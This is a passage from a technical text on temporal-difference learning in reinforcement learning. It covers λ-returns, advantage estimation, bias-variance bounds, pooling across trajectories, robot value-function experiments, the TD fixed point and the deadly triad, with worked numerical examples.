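Choosing a single n is somewhat arbitrary, and the *λ-return* instead averages over all of them. It gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1:

G^λ = (1 − λ)[G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …]

Each extra step multiplies the weight by λ, and the weights add up to 1. If the episode ends after T steps, every return from the T-th onwards is the complete return, which therefore gets all the remaining weight, λᵀ⁻¹.

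For example, suppose the prediction for a position is 0.6 and the game ends in a win four moves later. The predictions for the three positions in between are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.7. Without discounting, the n-step returns are these three numbers, followed by the result.

| λ | Weight on 0.65 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.7 | Weight on the result, 1 | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
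| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.512 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.8, the result gets more than half the weight in this example, but its share shrinks as the end gets further away. Forty moves before the end, the result would get a weight of 0.8³⁹, or less than 0.0002. The same λ therefore gives almost pure bootstrapping early in a long game and close to Monte Carlo learning near the end.

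Sutton introduced this family of methods as TD(λ), which is why the one-step rule is called TD(0). In his version, whenever the prediction changes from one state to the next, the learner also adjusts the predictions for earlier states, and the adjustment is multiplied by λ for each step back. The learner needs only a fading record of the states visited, so it can learn at each step without storing the episode. If it applies the changes at the end of the episode, they equal those from training on the λ-return. Sutton proved that for linear predictors with λ = 1, the total change per episode equals the change from training on final results.

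On the A, B chain with λ = 0.5, the win in the first game raises A's prediction to 0.525 and B's to 0.55. In the second game, A's target is 0.275, halfway between B's prediction (0.55) and the loss (0), which brings A back to 0.5. Both results affect A, but less strongly than under Monte Carlo learning.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Methods that train a policy often need to know whether a particular action was better or worse than the policy's usual choice. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it from a weighted sum of TD errors:

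advantage estimate = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

This is the λ-return minus the current prediction. An n-step return minus V(s) equals the sum of the first n discounted TD errors, because the predictions in between cancel. The error δ₁ appears in every n-step return except the one-step return, and the weights of those returns add up to λ. The error δ₂ appears in all but the one-step and two-step returns, and the remaining weights add up to λ². In the example above, the TD errors are 0.05, −0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 0.5, their weighted sum is 0.0625, and adding it to the prediction of 0.6 gives the λ-return of 0.6625.

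With λ = 0, the estimate is the single TD error δ₀, which is unbiased if the value function is correct and generally biased otherwise. With λ = 1, it is the observed return minus V(s). An error in V(s) then shifts the estimate by the same amount for every action, so it does not bias the average direction of the policy update. However, the estimate then includes all the noise in the return.

Schulman and colleagues also compare λ and γ in problems where the real goal is the undiscounted total reward. Setting γ below 1 reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but it introduces bias even with a perfect value function, because those rewards still count toward the goal. Setting λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the value function is wrong. In their experiments, which included teaching simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, the best λ was much lower than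 the best γ. They thought this was probably because λ introduces far less bias than γ when the value function is reasonably accurate.

### The random-walk experiment

Sutton compared the settings of λ on a problem small enough that the true values are known. Five squares stand in a row, and each walk starts on the middle one. At every step the walk moves left or right with equal probability, and it ends when it steps off either end. The result is 1 if it leaves on the right and 0 if on the left. The true values of the squares, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

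He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1. A walk takes nine steps on average, so a training set contains about 90 steps but only ten outcomes.

In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was lowest with λ = 0 and highest with λ = 1. Training with λ = 1 minimises the squared error against the actual results of the ten training walks, but that does not guarantee the best predictions for new walks. Suppose only one of the ten walks reaches the leftmost square, and it then wanders back and leaves on the right. Training on results drives the prediction for that square to 1. TD(0) drives it to the prediction for the neighbouring square, which is based on every training walk that passed through that neighbour.

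In the second experiment, the learner was trained on each training set only once, starting from predictions of 0.5. With the best step size for each λ, error was lowest at a λ of about 0.3 and again highest at λ = 1. λ = 0 was no longer the best because of the delay shown on the A, B chain. TD(0) uses the result of a walk to correct only the last square before the end, so the correction needs further walks to reach earlier squares. With a moderate λ, the same result also partly corrects the earlier squares at once.

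*Lecture 8* reports that intermediate values also did best over the first ten episodes of a longer version of the problem with 19 squares. But the best λ is not always 0.3. Both problems satisfy the Markov property exactly and use a table, and the starting prediction of 0.5 is already correct for the middle square. The two experiments on five squares used the same walks but had different best values of λ, because one allowed repeated passes and the other did not. In *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, Singh and Dayan calculated exact bias and variance curves for various small chains, which also show how sensitive TD learning is to λ and the step size.

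### What a longer n buys and costs

Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned the trade-off into a formula. To keep the analysis simple, they let learning proceed in phases. In each phase, the learner makes N fresh runs from every state, and it replaces each prediction with the average of the N resulting n-step returns. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the largest error before the phase is e, then with probability at least 1 − ε their bound on the largest error afterwards is

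new error ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] × √(3 log(n/ε)/N) + γⁿe

The first term comes from noise in the n observed rewards. It grows with n because a longer target contains more random rewards, and it shrinks as the number of runs increases. The second term is the bias from the old predictions, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each additional step.

The table shows the result of applying the bound phase after phase, starting from an error of 1. It uses one of Kearns and Singh's settings, with γ = 0.9, N = 3,000 and ε = 0.1.

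| Steps per target (n) | Bound after 1 phase | Bound after 5 phases | Bound in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A long target reduces the error from bad initial predictions faster than a short one, but its remaining error is higher because it is noisier. Of the four lengths, 25 steps is best after one phase, five after five phases, and one in the long run. More data per phase favours longer targets. With 30,000 runs per phase instead of 3,000, ten steps is best after five phases. The λ-return follows the same pattern. Its bias factor is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), so with γ = 0.9, a λ of 0.9 reduces the old error about as much as a seven-step return.

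A learner should therefore start with a large n and reduce it as its predictions improve. Kearns and Singh tested this on a ring of five states, where the process moved to the next state 95% of the time and otherwise stayed where it was. Two neighbouring states gave rewards of +1 and −1. Over 5,000 simulated repetitions, larger values of n reduced the error faster but left a larger final error, as the bound predicts, and a decreasing schedule did better than every fixed n they tried. They chose this schedule using the measured errors, which requires knowing the true values, so in practice a learner would have to guess when to reduce n.

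The table also makes long targets look better than they are, since a phase with n = 25 takes 25 times as many steps as a phase with n = 1. With 25 steps per run, the learner could have one phase of 25-step targets, five phases of five-step targets, or 25 phases of one-step targets, with bounds of 0.76, 0.65 and 0.52 respectively. The inherited bias is 0.9²⁵ in all three cases, and only the noise differs. Pan and Schölkopf proved a matching result for the actual variance. With the same starting predictions and number of samples, several short updates have the same expected outcome as one long update and no more variance. This comparison suits a simulator that can restart from any state. When a learner has to play its games to the end anyway, it collects the later rewards without taking extra steps, and a larger n mainly delays each update.

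Pan and Schölkopf also point out that the bound's noise term covers the rewards along the way but not the randomness in which state the run reaches after n steps, or the noise already in the earlier predictions. In a board game that gives no reward until the end, the rewards before then have no noise, and all the uncertainty is in which position comes next. In such games, the bound therefore shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

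## When learning from later predictions is more accurate

In a well-known textbook puzzle, the two methods estimate the values of two states, A and B, from the same eight games and get different answers. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. One game started in A, moved to B and ended in a loss. The other seven started in B, and six of them ended in wins.

Most people value B at 3/4, since six of the eight games that visited B were wins. A is harder to value because the evidence conflicts. The only game that visited A was a loss, which suggests a value of 0, but that game went straight from A to B, so if B is worth 3/4, A should be too.

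If each method goes through the eight games repeatedly until its predictions stop changing (*batch* training), Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of A as 0 and TD learning estimates it as 3/4. The Monte Carlo estimate fits the one recorded game from A exactly and requires no assumption about how A and B are related, but it rests on a single outcome. The TD estimate is the exact value in the most likely model of the data, in which A always leads to B and B wins three times in four. It relies on the Markov property, which here means that a game that has reached B has the same prospects whether it came from A or started in B. If that holds, and A does always lead to B, the TD estimate for A rests on eight games instead of one, and its variance is an eighth as large.

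Eight games are too few to show whether the property holds. If games that reach B are won three times in four, a single loss after A is unsurprising. Twenty games from A, all lost, would be strong evidence against the property, because if it held, all six wins would fall among the seven games that started in B only about once in 42,000 times. Batch TD learning would still give A and B the same value, 6/27 or about 0.22, while Monte Carlo learning would keep A at 0.

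An exercise in *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives a more everyday example. A driver who has commuted for years moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. A Monte Carlo learner has to predict travel time from the new office using complete journeys, whose durations also depend on traffic unrelated to the office's location. A TD learner already has good predictions from the highway onward, so it only has to learn the stretch before the highway.

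### Why a later value is a less noisy target

The *law of total variance* divides the noise in an outcome into what the next step reveals and what remains afterwards. If G is the outcome from state s, and s′ is the next state, then

variance of G = variance of v(s′) + average of [variance of G once s′ is known]

Suppose the learner knew the exact value v(s′) and used it as the target for s. By the Bellman equation, this target has the same average as G, v(s), so it is also unbiased. Its variance is the variance of v(s′), which was 0.04 in the 60% position, compared with 0.24 for G. The variance of v(s′) is never larger than that of G, and the two are equal only if nothing random happens after s′.

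*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify TD training for a model that predicts whether a robot will complete its task. The argument is correct, but it assumes that v(s′) is known, and a real learner has to estimate v(s′) from the same limited data. If every game that reached B had come from A, the estimate for B would be the average of the same outcomes that Monte Carlo learning uses for A, and both methods would give the same estimate for A. TD learning did better in the puzzle (assuming the Markov property) because seven other games had also visited B.

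### The pooling coefficient

How much TD learning gains therefore depends on how much of the evidence about later states comes from elsewhere. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, turned this into an exact result. Earlier proofs had shown that batch TD learning is at least as accurate as Monte Carlo learning, but not by how much. Their theorem covers a learner that keeps a table of values and trains on n independent episodes under a fixed policy. As n grows,

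(mean squared error of TD) / (mean squared error of Monte Carlo) → C(s)

They call C(s) the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*. It is a weighted average over the states s′ that an episode can visit from s onward, including s itself:

- The quantity averaged is the share of all visits to s′ in the data that come after a visit to s.
- The weight of s′ is proportional to the expected number of visits to s′ in an episode from s, multiplied by the variance of the next reward plus the value of the state after s′. This variance is the noise that a single step from s′ adds.

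The formula holds because a return accumulates noise at each step. Monte Carlo learning averages the noise from a step at s′ only over the episodes that passed through s, while TD learning averages it over every visit to s′. If one in ten visits to s′ came through s, TD learning has ten times as many samples of that step, so the step contributes a tenth as much variance.

C(s) is at most 1. It equals 1 when no episode from elsewhere joins the paths that follow s, and then TD learning has no advantage. In the puzzle, the step from A adds no noise because A always leads to B. B therefore gets all the weight, and since one in eight visits to B came from A, C(A) is 1/8.

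### One hundred web pages

Cheikhi and Russo illustrate pooling with a shop testing 100 designs for a web page. Each visitor sees one design at random and either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone. Some who reach it buy. A purchase is worth 1, so the value of a design is the probability that someone who sees it will buy.

Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 5% of those who click buy. Every design then has a value of 0.005, and the typical design sells five items. Monte Carlo learning estimates each value as purchases divided by visitors. TD learning multiplies the design's own click rate by a purchase rate estimated from everyone who reached the checkout, about 10,000 people. The variances are

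Monte Carlo: 0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000 ≈ 4.98 × 10⁻⁶

TD: 0.05² × (0.1 × 0.9) / 1,000 + 0.1² × (0.05 × 0.95) / 10,000 ≈ 0.27 × 10⁻⁶

The ratio is about 0.055, an 18-fold reduction. To match it, Monte Carlo learning would need about 18,000 visitors per design.

The theorem gives the same figure. About 95.5% of the noise in a single visitor's result arises at the checkout, and any one design supplies only one in 100 checkout visits. The other 4.5% arises when the visitor decides whether to click, and other designs provide no data about that decision. The coefficient is therefore 0.955 × 0.01 + 0.045 × 1, or about 0.055. Adding more designs would barely help, because the ratio cannot fall below 0.045.

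The difference matters when the shop chooses the best-looking design. All 100 designs here are equally good, but the luckiest will typically record about 11 purchases instead of the expected five, so Monte Carlo learning would make it look more than twice as good as it is. With TD learning, the luckiest design would look about 25% better than it is.

### When the history still matters

Now suppose one design describes the product more fully, so the people who click through from it are more serious, and 8% of them buy. That design's true value is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The checkout state no longer has the Markov property, because the chance of a purchase depends on how the visitor got there.

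TD learning still uses one purchase rate for everybody. With 99 designs at 5% and one at 8%, this rate converges to 5.03%, so the estimate for the unusual design converges to 0.00503. This is a bias of about −0.003, and more visitors do not remove it. The table shows the mean squared error for the unusual design, in millionths.

| Visitors per design | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 12 |
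| 1,000 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 8.8 |

With 100 visitors per design, TD learning is almost seven times as accurate even though its assumption is false. The two methods are equally accurate at about 870 visitors, and beyond that Monte Carlo learning has a growing advantage. For the other 99 designs, the bias is only about 0.6% of their value. Averaged over all the designs, TD learning would therefore look very accurate for a long time, even while failing to identify the one design the shop was trying to find.

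The shop could include the design the visitor saw in the state, so that "checkout after design 7" and "checkout after design 8" become separate states. This restores the Markov property, but the designs then share no data, and TD learning gives the same answers as Monte Carlo learning.

A compromise may be possible. Suppose instead that ten of the designs offer a discount, that 8% of the people who click through from them buy, and that the rate for the other 90 is 5%. A state that remembers only whether there was a discount is enough to remove the bias. Each discount design still pools its checkout data with nine others, and its coefficient is about 0.165, a sixfold reduction in error. But the shop has to know that the discount is what matters. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should discover such a state description from data. (A neural network makes this choice implicitly, when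 it learns which states to treat alike.)

### Comparing two states

Cheikhi and Russo also simulated longer problems. In one set, each episode passed through a series of layers with five states in each, moving at random from one layer to the next and collecting a noisy reward at every step. With 2,000 episodes and a horizon of 120 steps, the mean squared error of the values learned by TD was about one fifth of the error with Monte Carlo learning. Pooling data over five starting states should give roughly this reduction.

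TD learning's error in estimating the difference between the values of two starting states was up to 100 times lower than Monte Carlo's. The Monte Carlo error grew in proportion to the length of the episode, while the TD error stayed constant. In episodes longer than 20 steps, TD learning estimated the difference between two values more accurately than it estimated either value.

In a simple example, a learner tries each of two actions n times. Each action gives a random reward with a variance of 1, and both lead to the same state. From there, 119 more rewards follow, each also with a variance of 1.

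| Variance of the estimate | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one action | 120/n | 60.5/n |
| Difference between the actions | 240/n | 2/n |

When estimating the value of one action, TD learning only halves the variance, because it pools the 119 later rewards over 2n episodes instead of n. When estimating the difference between the two actions' values, it removes the variance from those rewards entirely, because it adds the same estimate of the shared state's value to both actions and any error in that estimate cancels. Monte Carlo learning uses separate episodes for each action, so the random variation in their later rewards doesn't cancel.

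This is useful because choosing between actions requires only the difference in their values. A chess program that overestimates two moves by the same amount will still pick the better one.

The *trajectory crossing time*, H, measures how soon this cancellation can begin. Two episodes, one starting from each state, have crossed once both have visited the same state, even if they visited it at different times. H is the average time this takes when the episodes are paired to cross as early as possible, without changing the probabilities of the episodes from either state.

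If σ² is the largest variance that any single step adds, and p is the probability that an episode visits the less common of the two states, then for a large number N of episodes

mean squared error of the TD difference ≤ 2σ²H / (pN)

The bound does not depend on the length of the episode. In the example with two actions, H = 1, p = 1/2 and N = 2n, so the bound is 2/n, which equals the variance in the table. For Monte Carlo learning, Cheikhi and Russo prove a lower bound that grows with the expected length of the episode if no episode visits both states.

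Pooling can also fail in problems that do have the Markov property. In another simulation, Cheikhi and Russo had episodes from different starting states follow separate paths before merging, and varied when the paths merged. TD learning gained less when the paths merged later, and when they met only at the end, both methods produced identical estimates. For ten equally common starting states and 19 equally noisy steps, the theorem gives an error ratio of 0.15 if the paths merge after one step and 0.57 if they merge after ten.

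### Learning from fresh data

The pooling theorem applies to a fixed collection of episodes that the learner reuses until its predictions settle. Many learners instead collect new data, update their predictions and throw the data away. Pan and Schölkopf studied this case using Kearns and Singh's phases, each of which collects n fresh runs from every state. They proved that, for targets of any length, the variance of a TD prediction after many phases is at most the variance of an average of n complete returns.

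According to Pan and Schölkopf, the usual explanation that bootstrapping adds some bias but reduces noise is incomplete. If all the predictions are exactly right at the start, there is no bias to trade for less noise, and TD updates can only make the predictions less accurate, because each update adds noise from the new runs and later updates pass that noise on to other states. The usual explanation does not show why this accumulated noise stays below the Monte Carlo level.

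They again explain this as a form of pooling. Suppose eight runs from a state end in eight different states after a few steps. Each of those states has a prediction that averaged eight independent runs in the previous phase, so the new prediction indirectly draws on 64 runs. If all eight runs instead end in the same state, the new prediction averages eight copies of the same old prediction, which does not reduce its error. The TD variance can then be as high as the Monte Carlo variance. More generally, the two are equal when the errors in the predictions being averaged are perfectly correlated.

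Pan and Schölkopf tested this on a ring of eight states. At each step the learner chose one of two actions at random, received a reward of +1/4 or −1/4 depending on the action, and moved to the next state, so the true value of every state was 0. With γ = 0.99 and eight runs per phase, the variance of the Monte Carlo estimate was about 0.39. Over 2,500 phases, the TD error approached the Monte Carlo error whether the targets were 4, 16 or 64 steps long, although the Kearns and Singh bound would suggest a larger final error for longer targets.

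They then gave the learner a 25% chance of staying where it was at each step. This randomness didn't change the Monte Carlo variance, since all the states have the same value and rewards. It made the TD predictions more accurate, because runs from the same state now ended in different places. Longer targets also began to show the familiar pattern of faster learning and a larger final error.

Both this analysis and the pooling theorem assume a table of values. Pan and Schölkopf also assume independent samples, and they say it is unclear how far their results extend to a learner whose data come from successive states of one run.

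### Subtracting the luck of the policy

A *control variate* can reduce the noise further. It is a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the noise, so subtracting its deviation from that average makes the target less noisy without introducing bias. Pan and Schölkopf use the advantage of the action taken, which averages zero over actions sampled from the policy.

Suppose that in the 60% position the program chooses at random between a move to a position worth 0.8 and a move to one worth 0.4. The advantages of the moves are +0.2 and −0.2, so the learner subtracts 0.2 from the outcome after the better move and adds 0.2 after the worse one. The average target is still 0.6, but its variance drops from 0.24 to 0.20. Doing this for every move removes all the noise from the policy's choices and leaves only the randomness of the world, such as dice.

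When a chess program plays itself, all the randomness comes from the policy, so exact advantages would remove all the noise. But exact advantages would require knowing how much better one position is than another, which is most of what the learner has to learn. In practice, it has to estimate the advantages and the values together. *Direct Advantage Estimation* does this by fitting both to the same runs with least squares.

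On the ring, where the actions determined the rewards, this method removed nearly all the noise from each update. Pan and Schölkopf then blanked out a random 20% of the rewards. Because this blanking does not depend on the action, even exact advantages can remove only 80% of the Monte Carlo variance. With 16 or more actions and only eight runs from each state, the data from a given phase did not include most actions. The method's estimates became less accurate, but they were still more accurate than those of plain TD learning. The method requires extra memory and computation, and its theoretical guarantee holds only when there is enough data to estimate the advantages well.

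### Evidence from robot learning

Wu and colleagues compared the two training targets using a neural network instead of a table. They trained a vision-language model to predict whether a robot arm would complete its task, given a description of the task and recent camera images. The training data were 1,600 attempts, 890 of them successful, from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. One version learned from the final result of each attempt, and the other learned from its own later predictions.

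The table compares the two versions on all 40 tasks and on the ten longest. Wu and colleagues used recordings of expert demonstrations for the two measures of order in time, and 400 new attempts, about half of them successful, for the other two.

| Measure | TD, all | Monte Carlo, all | TD, long tasks | Monte Carlo, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during a demonstration (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
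| Predictions fall when it runs backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Separation of successes from failures (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error of the last prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

TD training did much better on order in time and somewhat better at separating successes from failures, while Monte Carlo training had the lower squared error. Wu and colleagues conclude that TD training provides more informative feedback, which may be right for teaching a robot which of its movements helped. TD training's better scores are weaker evidence that its predictions are closer to the true probabilities of success. An accurate prediction need not rise steadily during a demonstration. If a policy nearly always succeeds, the correct prediction is close to 1 from the start and has little room to rise.

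The squared error covers only the last prediction of each attempt, so it does not settle the question either. By then the images often show whether the robot has succeeded, and the TD version also trains on the actual result. In theory, the gain from TD is largest much earlier in the attempt, when most of the randomness is still to come. Checking those earlier predictions would require restarting the robot many times from the same half-finished task and counting how often it succeeds.

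Wu and colleagues show two attempts in detail. In the failed one, the robot never got a firm grip on the object, but the Monte Carlo version still predicted a fairly high chance of success, while the TD version's predictions stayed low throughout. In the successful one, the Monte Carlo predictions were high throughout. One possible reason is that the Monte Carlo version partly memorised the attempts, because all the images from an attempt share one result, as the positions from each game did for AlphaGo's first value network.

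Wu and colleagues tested how many past images to show the model, a choice that raises a problem similar to that of the checkout page. On one group of ten tasks, going from one image to five improved all the measures of order and separation. With more than five, the predictions became worse at separating successes from failures and at falling when a demonstration ran backwards. They suggest that a long history keeps the predictions high after the robot has started to go wrong. A longer history also makes fewer situations look alike, which would reduce pooling and could explain the decline too, but we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

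*ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, uses both kinds of target. It first trains a value function on observed returns, which the researchers consider stable for large and varied collections of data, then fine-tunes it for a particular task on bootstrapped targets. The researchers compared the two versions on a recording of a humanoid robot that fails to erase a whiteboard properly and then tries again. The predictions of the version trained only on returns were noisy, while those of the fine-tuned version fell during the failure and rose during the recovery. However, this is a single recording, and the fine-tuning method also gives extra weight to targets above the current prediction, so the difference might come from that weighting instead of from bootstrapping.

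Bootstrapping can also estimate the value of a policy other than the one that generated the data. Suppose state A always leads to state B, where one action wins 90% of the time and another wins 30%, and the recorded policy chose the better action only a quarter of the time. The expected outcome from A under that policy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, and recording more of its games doesn't change this. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in B, it can use the estimate for the better action as A's target and arrive at 0.9, the value under a policy that always chooses the better action. This requires enough examples of both actions, but no recorded games from that policy.

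Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeQ*, rely on this to improve robot policies that learned by imitating people. To compute a target, they sample eight next movements from the policy and use the one with the highest predicted value. They note that TD learning is unreliable in long tasks because errors build up from one prediction to the next, and that training on observed returns avoids this. They keep TD learning but shorten the task. The value function predicts only whether the robot will complete its current subtask, such as putting a hanger into a shirt sleeve, and no target uses a prediction from beyond the end of that subtask. As a result, the predictions do not account for whether the way the robot finishes one subtask makes the next one harder.

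## Errors that learning from predictions creates

A bootstrapped target inherits the errors of the prediction it uses. Often this bias fades as the predictions improve, so it only slows learning. In the corridor of three squares, for example, three sweeps removed the starting error completely.

Other biases remain however long the learner trains. One comes from a state that leaves out relevant history, as on the checkout page. Even when the state is complete, bias can persist because the learner cannot represent the true values, because each update makes the next one larger, or because the learner builds its targets by picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

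### The TD fixed point

Nearly every practical learner has far fewer weights than there are states, so some error is unavoidable. The *best fit* is the set of predictions the learner can represent that has the smallest mean squared distance from the true values, counting each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. Training on outcomes moves predictions toward the best fit, but TD learning generally converges to different predictions.

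Suppose a game follows one of two equally likely routes. One goes from A₁ to B₁ and ends in a win, and the other goes from A₂ to B₂ and ends in a loss. The learner has separate predictions for A₁ and A₂ but cannot tell B₁ from B₂, so it makes the same prediction for both.

| State | True value | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
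| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both methods give the B states 0.5, which is the best either can do. Monte Carlo learning gets the A states right. TD learning could represent the correct values for the A states too, but it trains them on the shared prediction for the B states, so it gives them 0.5 as well. Its predictions have reached the *TD fixed point*, where the average update is zero, so more games will not change them. With a λ of 0.5, half the weight would go to the actual result, and A₁ and A₂ would settle at 0.75 and 0.25.

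The error spreads to more states when the route is longer. If 99 distinguishable states led to each B state, TD learning with λ = 0 would give all of them a value of 0.5. Its root-mean-square error would be 0.5, compared with 0.05 for Monte Carlo learning, which would be wrong only at the B states.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, put a limit on this damage for linear predictors, which compute a value as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. They studied a learner that follows one policy along a single endless trajectory. They proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 and that its predictions then satisfy

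error of TD(λ) ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)] × error of the best fit

Error here is the root-mean-square distance from the true values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for λ = 0, 50.5 for λ = 0.5, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. If the learner can represent the true values exactly, both the best fit and TD have zero error.

The factor of 100 is a ceiling, and for λ = 0 a short geometric argument lowers it a good deal. Let v be the true values, u the best fit and V the TD fixed point. V is the best fit to the average targets computed from V, and u is the best fit to the average targets computed from v, because by the Bellman equation those targets are v itself. Averaging over next states cannot increase the distance between two sets of values, and nor can fitting, while discounting shrinks it by γ. The distance from V to u is therefore at most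 γ times the distance from V to v. The gap between v and u is at right angles to everything the learner can represent, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

(distance V to v)² = (distance u to v)² + (distance V to u)²

Combining the two gives a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 7.1 when γ = 0.99. The averaging step depends on weighting the states by how often the policy visits them. With other weights, that step can fail, and learning can fail to converge.

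### How an error leaks into other states

Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the spread of such errors as *leakage*. For example, a wall that nobody can cross might divide a map into a right half with high rewards and a left half with none. State s₁ is just to the right of the wall, and s₃ is just to the left. State s₂ is far from the wall in the left half, on a path that leads to s₃.

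A smooth network gives nearby points similar values, so the high value of s₁ pulls up the prediction for s₃. Suppose the true value of s₃ is 0 and the network predicts 4. Monte Carlo learning trains s₂ on the returns observed after it, which are all 0, so the error stays near the wall. TD learning trains s₂ on the prediction of 4 for s₃ (ignoring the discount), then trains the states leading to s₂ on its inflated prediction, so the error spreads into the left half. When Penedones and colleagues trained networks on a map with two sealed rooms, Monte Carlo learning overestimated only a narrow strip along the wall, while TD learning overestimated a much larger part of the empty room.

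TD can still be the better choice despite leakage, because pooling reduces its variance. In another of their examples, each episode begins with one of k equally likely moves. The routes later meet and end in the same random reward, with variance σ². After n episodes, the variance of the value estimate following a particular move is about kσ²/n for Monte Carlo learning and σ²/n for TD. If the network's estimate for a state on that route is off by a fixed amount β, TD passes this error back, which adds β² to its mean squared error. The two methods are then equally accurate at n = (k − 1)σ²/β². With ten moves, a variance of 1 and an error of 0.1, TD is more accurate for fewer than 900 episodes.

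Since the better method can differ from state to state, *Adaptive TD* chooses separately for each one. It first trains several networks on observed returns and uses their disagreement to compute a range of plausible values for each state. It then runs ordinary TD learning, but when a TD target falls outside the range, it uses the middle of the range instead.

The experiments used three networks and 95% ranges. With only three networks, the formula allows a margin of about five standard deviations on either side of their mean prediction. If the networks predict 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the method accepts any TD target between 0.35 and 0.85. The check therefore catches large leakage but lets small errors through. If the range misses the true value, the method also rejects correct targets.

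On two-dimensional maps, Adaptive TD benefited from bootstrapping when there were few episodes and stayed close to Monte Carlo learning when there were many. On four Atari games, plain TD did well with every amount of data, and Adaptive TD came close. Penedones and colleagues think the ranges may have been so wide on these games that the method mostly reduced to TD. A fixed λ was less dependable. Setting it to 0.75 was competitive on the difficult maps but was the worst setting they tried on every Atari game.

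### Predictions that grow without limit

Unlike in the cases above, the predictions sometimes never converge, even when the learner could represent the correct value function exactly.

Take a learner with a single weight, w. Its prediction is w for one state and 2w for another. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose w starts at 10 and the learner updates only the first state. The target is 2γw, so the TD error is (2γ − 1)w and the update is

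new w = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

If γ is above 0.5, the factor in brackets is greater than 1. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows from 10 to 10.98 and then to 12.06, and after 100 updates it is about 115,000. Each update raises the first prediction towards the second, but both depend on w, so the second rises twice as much and the gap widens. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

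The explosion needs three ingredients, which Sutton and Andrew Barto named the *deadly triad*:

- *Function approximation*: states share weights, so changing one prediction changes others.
- *Bootstrapping*: targets depend on predictions.
- *Off-policy training*: the learner updates states or actions in different proportions from those in which the policy it is evaluating would meet them.

Removing any one of them stops the growth here. With a table, raising the first prediction would not change the second, and the first would settle at γ times the second. A Monte Carlo target would be the observed return of 0, so each update would multiply w by 0.9.

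Off-policy training can cause errors to grow because it lets the learner skip the update that would correct the second state's prediction. Suppose that state always ends the episode with a reward of 0. Updating it changes w by −4αw, since its prediction is too high by 2w and changes by 2 for every unit of w. A learner that follows the policy leaves the second state every time it enters, so it makes both updates equally often, and each pair of updates multiplies w by about 0.7. The predictions still grow without limit if the learner updates the second state less than about once for every four updates of the first. Recorded data can easily have too few transitions out of the second state, for instance when the policy being evaluated prefers actions that the policy that produced the data seldom took.

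When a learner trains on its own predictions, its weights can diverge even with more data and exact averages. A standard counterexample, due to Leemon Baird, has seven states, no rewards and enough weights to represent every value exactly. If the learner updates all seven states equally often, the weights diverge even when it computes each average target without sampling noise. The weights converge if it instead updates each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it.

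These examples show that the combination can fail, but not that it usually does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) point out that several algorithms succeed while using all three ingredients, which the theory doesn't fully explain. One of them is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from stored experience.

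DQN computes its targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the main network. The copy stays fixed for many updates or follows the main network slowly, so the targets don't move each time the learner adjusts a weight. In the example with w and 2w, a copy frozen at 10 gives a fixed target of 19.8. After the learner moves w to 19.8 and refreshes the copy, the next target is 39.2, so w still diverges, but in stages. A target network steadies learning between refreshes but cannot by itself make a divergent problem converge.

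### Overestimation from taking a maximum

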